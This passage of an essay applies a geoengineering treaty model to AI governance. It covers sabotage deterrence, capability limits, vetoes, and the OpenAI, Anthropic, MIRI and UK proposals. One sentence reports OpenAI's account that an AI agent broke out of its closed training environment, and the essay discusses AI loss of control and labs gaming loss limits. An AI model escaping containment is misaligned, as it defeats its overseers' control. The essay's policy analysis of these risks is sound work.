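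| Disagreement, Δ (°C) | If B cannot counteract | If B can counteract | Effect of the threat on the combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Both cool | Both cool | None |
| 0.4 to 0.96 | A cools alone | Climate clash | Worse |
| 0.96 to 1 | A cools alone | Deployment treaty | Better |
| 1 to 1.79 | Deployment treaty | Deployment treaty | None |
| 1.79 to 2 | Deployment treaty | Moratorium treaty | Worse |
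| 2 to 2.8 | A cools alone | Moratorium treaty | Worse |
| Above 2.8 | A cools alone | Moratorium treaty | Better |

B causes the clash in the second row by refusing to sign. In the earlier example, where Δ is 0.8, a deployment treaty would give A −1.44 instead of −4.32, but it would give B −0.73 instead of −0.48. B does better in the clash because the temperature ends up nearer to what B wants and A does most of the spending.

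With these values, Δ must be between 0.96 and 1 for the threat to produce a deployment treaty that would not otherwise exist. Between 1 and 1.79, the two states would have signed one anyway, because A gets to share the cost while giving up only a little cooling, and B dislikes A's unopposed cooling enough to pay its share.

### An example with strong disagreement

Suppose that Δ is 2.4, so A would like the planet to be 4.4 °C cooler and B would like it 0.4 °C warmer.

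| Outcome | Temperature change | A's payoff | B's payoff | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cools alone | −2.93 °C | −6.45 | −11.11 | −17.56 |
| Climate clash | −1.60 °C | −23.52 | −12.00 | −35.52 |
| Deployment treaty | −1.78 °C | −7.27 | −5.14 | −12.41 |
| Moratorium treaty | 0 | −19.36 | −0.16 | −19.52 |

B would sign the deployment treaty whether or not it can counteract, but A would sign only if B can. The treaty would give A −7.27, which is worse than the −6.45 it gets from cooling alone but better than the −23.52 it would get in a clash.

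The threat also makes A willing to accept a moratorium, since even a payoff of −19.36 is better for A than the clash, and B much prefers a moratorium to the deployment treaty. Heyen and colleagues assume that when both treaties are acceptable and the states disagree about which is better, they sign the moratorium. Doing nothing is the status quo, and people may judge harm caused by an intervention more severely than harm caused by inaction. Under this rule, the threat lowers the combined payoff from −17.56 to −19.52, whereas the deployment treaty would have raised it by about 5.

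The tie-breaking rule is a reasonable assumption, but a different one would reverse the result. Heyen and colleagues acknowledge that they would judge counter-geoengineering much more favourably if they were sure states would choose the deployment treaty whenever both were possible. In a real negotiation, A might hold out for that treaty, believing that B also wanted to avoid a clash.

The model also excludes side payments, on the grounds that voters and governments often reject them. This omission matters in the example. Moving from a moratorium to the deployment treaty, A would gain 12.09 and B would lose 4.98, so A could pay B 8 and both would be better off. Payments could even replace the threat. If B could not counteract, B would gain 5.97 from the deployment treaty and A would lose only 0.82, so B could pay A 1 to agree. With payments, the two states could reach the best outcome whether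 or not B could counteract, and the threat would mainly determine who pays.

### The price of counteraction

Heyen and colleagues estimate *b*, *c* and *T̄* from published research, assuming two countries that each have an economy the size of the United States' in 2015. A country loses about nine billion dollars a year in growth if the planet is 1 °C away from that country's ideal temperature, and 1 °C of cooling costs about four billion. They take the planet to be 2.1 °C too warm on average. They leave Δ open because nobody has good estimates of the temperature each country wants.

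These figures put the boundaries in nearly the same places as in the table. At a Δ of 2.4, a moratorium would leave the two countries about 23 billion dollars a year worse off than unopposed cooling by A. The damage estimate is probably too low, because it counts lost growth in only a single year, and an economy that grows less this year will also be smaller next year. With a higher estimate, a treaty would be more likely when B can counteract, because a clash would hurt both countries more. If the damage were much smaller, or intervention much more expensive, the clash would occur over a wider range of disagreements.

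The clash becomes more common if warming is either much cheaper or much more expensive than cooling. When Δ is 1.2 and the two cost the same, B gets −1.92 in a clash and −1.35 from the deployment treaty, so it signs. If warming cost a twentieth as much as cooling at the same Δ, B would get −0.35 in a clash. That is better for B than either treaty, so it would have no reason to sign, even though A would badly want a deal.

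At the other extreme, where Δ is 2.4 and warming is a hundred times as expensive as cooling, B can afford so little warming that A loses only 6.65 in the clash. A therefore refuses the deployment treaty, just as it would if B had no threat.

Heyen and colleagues find that the deployment treaty does best when warming costs about five times as much as cooling, and the moratorium does best when it costs about a fifth as much. In the example with a Δ of 2.4, A's payoff from a clash at the higher cost would be −10.37, which is bad enough to make A sign the deployment treaty but not to make it accept a moratorium. A and B together therefore do better when B's threat to counter the cooling is weaker.

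For AI, the equivalent ratio is the cost of sabotage to the cost of the project, and it depends on what B does. A covert cyber operation costs almost nothing compared with a frontier data centre. Taken literally, that would put AI among the cases that favour a moratorium or a clash. The ratio is much higher for a missile strike once B includes the risk of war, so A might doubt the threat and refuse to compromise. A state that wants a deal on limited AI development may do best with an option between these two, though nobody has measured what ratio that would require.

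### What the treaty model leaves out

States in the model keep the treaties they sign. This is a large assumption, because both treaties give them a reason to cheat. In the example with a Δ of 2.4, A gets −19.36 under a moratorium and would get −6.45 by secretly resuming its cooling if B did nothing. B's ability to counteract the cooling might help enforce the treaty, but B would have to notice the cheating first.

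The model also assumes that each state knows exactly what the other wants and what both would lose in a clash. Without that knowledge, A might think B was bluffing and reject a treaty that would have left both better off. The game is played only once, so the states cannot build trust through small agreements or punish a broken promise later. Heyen and colleagues suggest extending the model to cover uncertainty, learning and a wider range of treaties.

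Another version of the model has seven countries, one of which, the free driver, wants far more cooling than the other six. The ability to counteract again makes a moratorium possible, since the free driver will give up cooling to avoid a clash. A deployment treaty among all seven remains fairly unattractive to the free driver, because every member's preferences count equally and it would be outnumbered. Treaties between the free driver and some of the others become possible over a much wider range of disagreements. An AI agreement might also start with the United States and a few other states, but it would do little to reassure China if China were not one of them.

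### Is there a middle level of AI?

Applying these results to AI is an inference. A deployment treaty is possible in the climate model because many temperatures lie between the one A wants and the one B wants. A similar AI treaty would need a level of capability that the leader considered useful enough and its rival considered safe enough.

OpenAI made a proposal along these lines in November 2026. In an essay on 22 November, Jakub Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much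 smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Pachocki has since told MIT Technology Review more bluntly that "we must establish a stopping point", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Limits that can rise have an advantage in bargaining, because a developer that accepts one gives up only the capabilities it can't yet monitor and can expect to get them later. But the parties would have to agree again at every step, and a developer that had just met the standard might not want to wait for another that hadn't.

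Constantin points out that OpenAI's leaders do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Heyen and colleagues can leave the last two questions aside because the states in their model keep their word, but rival governments would need to answer both.

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought pretraining loss had serious drawbacks as a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and laboratories could easily game it. He also thought it would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-4o and the more capable o1 share a loss of about 0.904. A limit of 0.9, for example, would have allowed both models and would not have restricted how much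 capability further training could add. A climate treaty that restricted only sulphur would have a similar gap, because it would still allow every other way of cooling the planet.

The two companies also measure loss on their own private code, so a loss of 0.9 at OpenAI can't be compared with 0.9 at Anthropic. A common test would solve this, but the companies would have to keep its text out of their training data and trust each other to do the same.

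Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a laboratory divides its computing power. The first comes closest to tracking the danger of an intelligence recursion. But a treaty that used all three would be harder to negotiate than one based on temperature, because a state might be ahead on one measure and behind on another.

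Both companies are asking laboratories to accept limits, whereas MAIM is about governments, though Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. If only American companies observed a limit, their Chinese competitors, whose best open model was about three months behind in December, would have a good chance to catch up. OpenAI's leaders similarly argue for shared rules, saying that cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind. Constantin reports that they also say OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment, and that the pause hurt the company competitively. This is some evidence that a developer will pause out of concern about control, without any threat from a rival, though the only account of the competitive harm comes from the company.

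### Why the two fears pull in different directions

In the climate model, both states live with the same temperature, whereas each state has its own level of AI capability. A treaty on AI therefore has to settle how capable AI may become and how large a gap in capability between the states is tolerable.

A small example with invented figures shows how differently the fear of losing control and the fear of domination affect bargaining. Suppose each state gains 1 for every unit of its own capability, and both lose half the square of the higher capability level, which represents the danger that the more advanced system escapes control. In the last column, each unit of lead also adds 1 to the leader's payoff and subtracts 1 from the follower's. A's payoff comes first.

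| | Only loss of control matters | The lead matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop at 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A goes to 2, B stops at 1 | 0, −1 | 1, −2 |
| Both go to 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both columns, the two states agree that 1 is the best shared limit. If they fear only loss of control, neither wants to be the first to exceed that limit, so the agreement needs little enforcement. If the lead matters too, A gains by breaking the limit, and both are likely to end up at 2 with no benefit to either. A greater danger would lower the limit they both want, but they would still be tempted to go somewhat beyond it. This conflict arises even though the two states want the same thing, whereas a climate clash requires them to want different temperatures.

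A threat of sabotage could help in the second column. Suppose A is already at 2 and B is at 1. A gets 1 and would not go back to a shared limit worth 0.5. But suppose A would get −2 if B sabotaged it, and thinks it has a chance *p* of escaping. A accepts the limit if

*p* − 2(1 − *p*) < 0.5,

which is true when *p* is below about 83 per cent. If escaping sabotage brought a decisive advantage worth 10 instead of 1, A would accept only if *p* were below 21 per cent. Two states could easily both rate their chances higher than that, and then no shared limit would satisfy them. In the climate model, by contrast, A always prefers the deployment treaty to a clash if cooling and warming cost the same, though B may not.

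Better safety research could make a settlement harder to reach. If developers learned to control very capable systems, the shared reason for a limit would weaken. But a rival would have more reason to fear domination, since a system that reliably obeys its owner is a better weapon. OpenAI's proposal would raise the limits as safety methods improve, so states that based a settlement on it would eventually have to deal with the gap between them.

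### Routes from deterrence to agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary measure while states develop verification and joint off-switches. Mazarr summarises the larger strategy as a combination of deterrence, nonproliferation (controlling the spread of capabilities such as advanced chips) and competitiveness (so that other states do not reach superintelligence first).

This route most closely resembles the one in the climate model, because the threat makes having no deal unattractive. For the same reason, the deal might not outlast the threat. In the example with a Δ of 2.4, A would abandon the deployment treaty if its payoff without one rose above −7.27. In AI, a developer that had dispersed and hardened its data centres might similarly decide it no longer needed the agreement. A joint off-switch could help if A could not easily remove it, and a ban on new fortifications would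 also protect the deal. The states would have to arrange both while the threat still worked.

MIRI would use deterrence to prevent anyone from building advanced AI. Its preferred red lines, on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, would lead towards an agreed halt, which MIRI accepts would delay some of the benefits of AI. It traces the idea to a 2023 article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Under that plan, unlike under MAIM, states would first agree to the rule and then use force to uphold it, so an attack would be easier to justify and a rival would have a clearer idea of what would provoke one.

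A halt is a weaker bargain in AI than in the climate model, for two reasons. First, a climate moratorium suits B because B is fairly content with the planet as it is. MIRI observes that neither the United States nor China seems likely to be content with the present balance in AI, since China wants to match or surpass the United States and many Americans want to stay ahead. Second, a climate moratorium has a natural starting point because nobody is cooling the planet yet. AI companies are already training and selling powerful models, so a halt would need a date, and almost any date would favour somebody. MIRI suggests pairing threats with inducements, such as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI. The climate model has no such side payments, but they seem essential if the leader in AI is to stop while it is ahead.

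Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, would remove the threat of attack. It has four parts: promises of restraint, better intelligence about other countries' AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and resilience against AI-related dangers. He expects promises alone to achieve little because the two governments distrust each other so much, but he thinks the promises could lead to cooperation on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

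In the climate model, if B promised never to counteract, A would go back to cooling alone unless their disagreement was moderate. Mazarr in effect assumes that disagreement over AI is moderate too. He notes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and do not expect a moment of severe strategic disadvantage. He concedes that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this. His plan also sets no limit on capability, so it is closer to a non-aggression pact than to a settlement over how far AI development should go.

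Britain has proposed starting with human control. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, which he warned might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, so the main rivals would be present.

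The compact focuses on the fear that the rivals share, which makes it the easiest of these agreements to begin. It is only a proposal, and a state could easily sign a statement of principle and then ignore it. But independent checks and incident reports would give governments information about one another's projects that they now have to get by spying. The checks and reports could also show whether the parties keep small promises, which would be useful to know before they tried to limit capability.

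### Abuse of a veto

A state that can force others to negotiate may ask for more than protection. Parker and colleagues feared this kind of extortion.

Suppose that nine countries would each gain 10 from a cooling programme and a tenth would lose 5. If the tenth can cancel the cooling at a cost of 3, its threat to do so is believable, because cancelling costs less than the loss it would avoid. Carrying out the threat would deprive the group of a net gain of 85. A payment of 5 would compensate the tenth country, but it could demand 40 and the other nine would still be better off paying than giving up the programme. They would also have trouble proving that its loss was only 5, because a country's preferred climate is partly a matter of its own judgement.

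A veto can do harm even without extortion. In the example with a Δ of 2.4, B asks only for the untouched climate it sincerely wants, yet the pair is worse off in total than if B had been unable to object.

The same power over AI would be easier to abuse. A state that could sabotage its rival's projects might demand advanced chips or an end to sanctions, and present the demand as a response to the danger of superintelligence. Outsiders would struggle to disprove this claim because they cannot see how advanced the rival's project is. Even threatening harmless targets to obtain inspections is, according to MIRI, a sort of blackmail that states have reason to resist. A state that gave in once could expect more demands.

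Agreement also becomes less likely as more states hold a veto. If five states could each block a project, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of approving it, all five would approve only about a third of the time. MAIM could give a veto to any state with capable hackers, including some that have no frontier AI and would lose little by blocking everyone else's.

There is still a case for a veto when a mistake would be disastrous. In Weitzman's voting scheme, the ideal majority equals λ, so it rises as doing too much becomes worse relative to doing too little. Giving every state a veto sets the required majority at 100 per cent, which would be right only if doing too much were incomparably worse than doing too little. Many people who fear losing control of superintelligence believe roughly that about the most dangerous projects. Few would say it about an AI system for designing medicines,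 so an agreement would have to limit the veto to a short list of dangerous activities and let someone other than the objecting state decide whether a project involved any of them.
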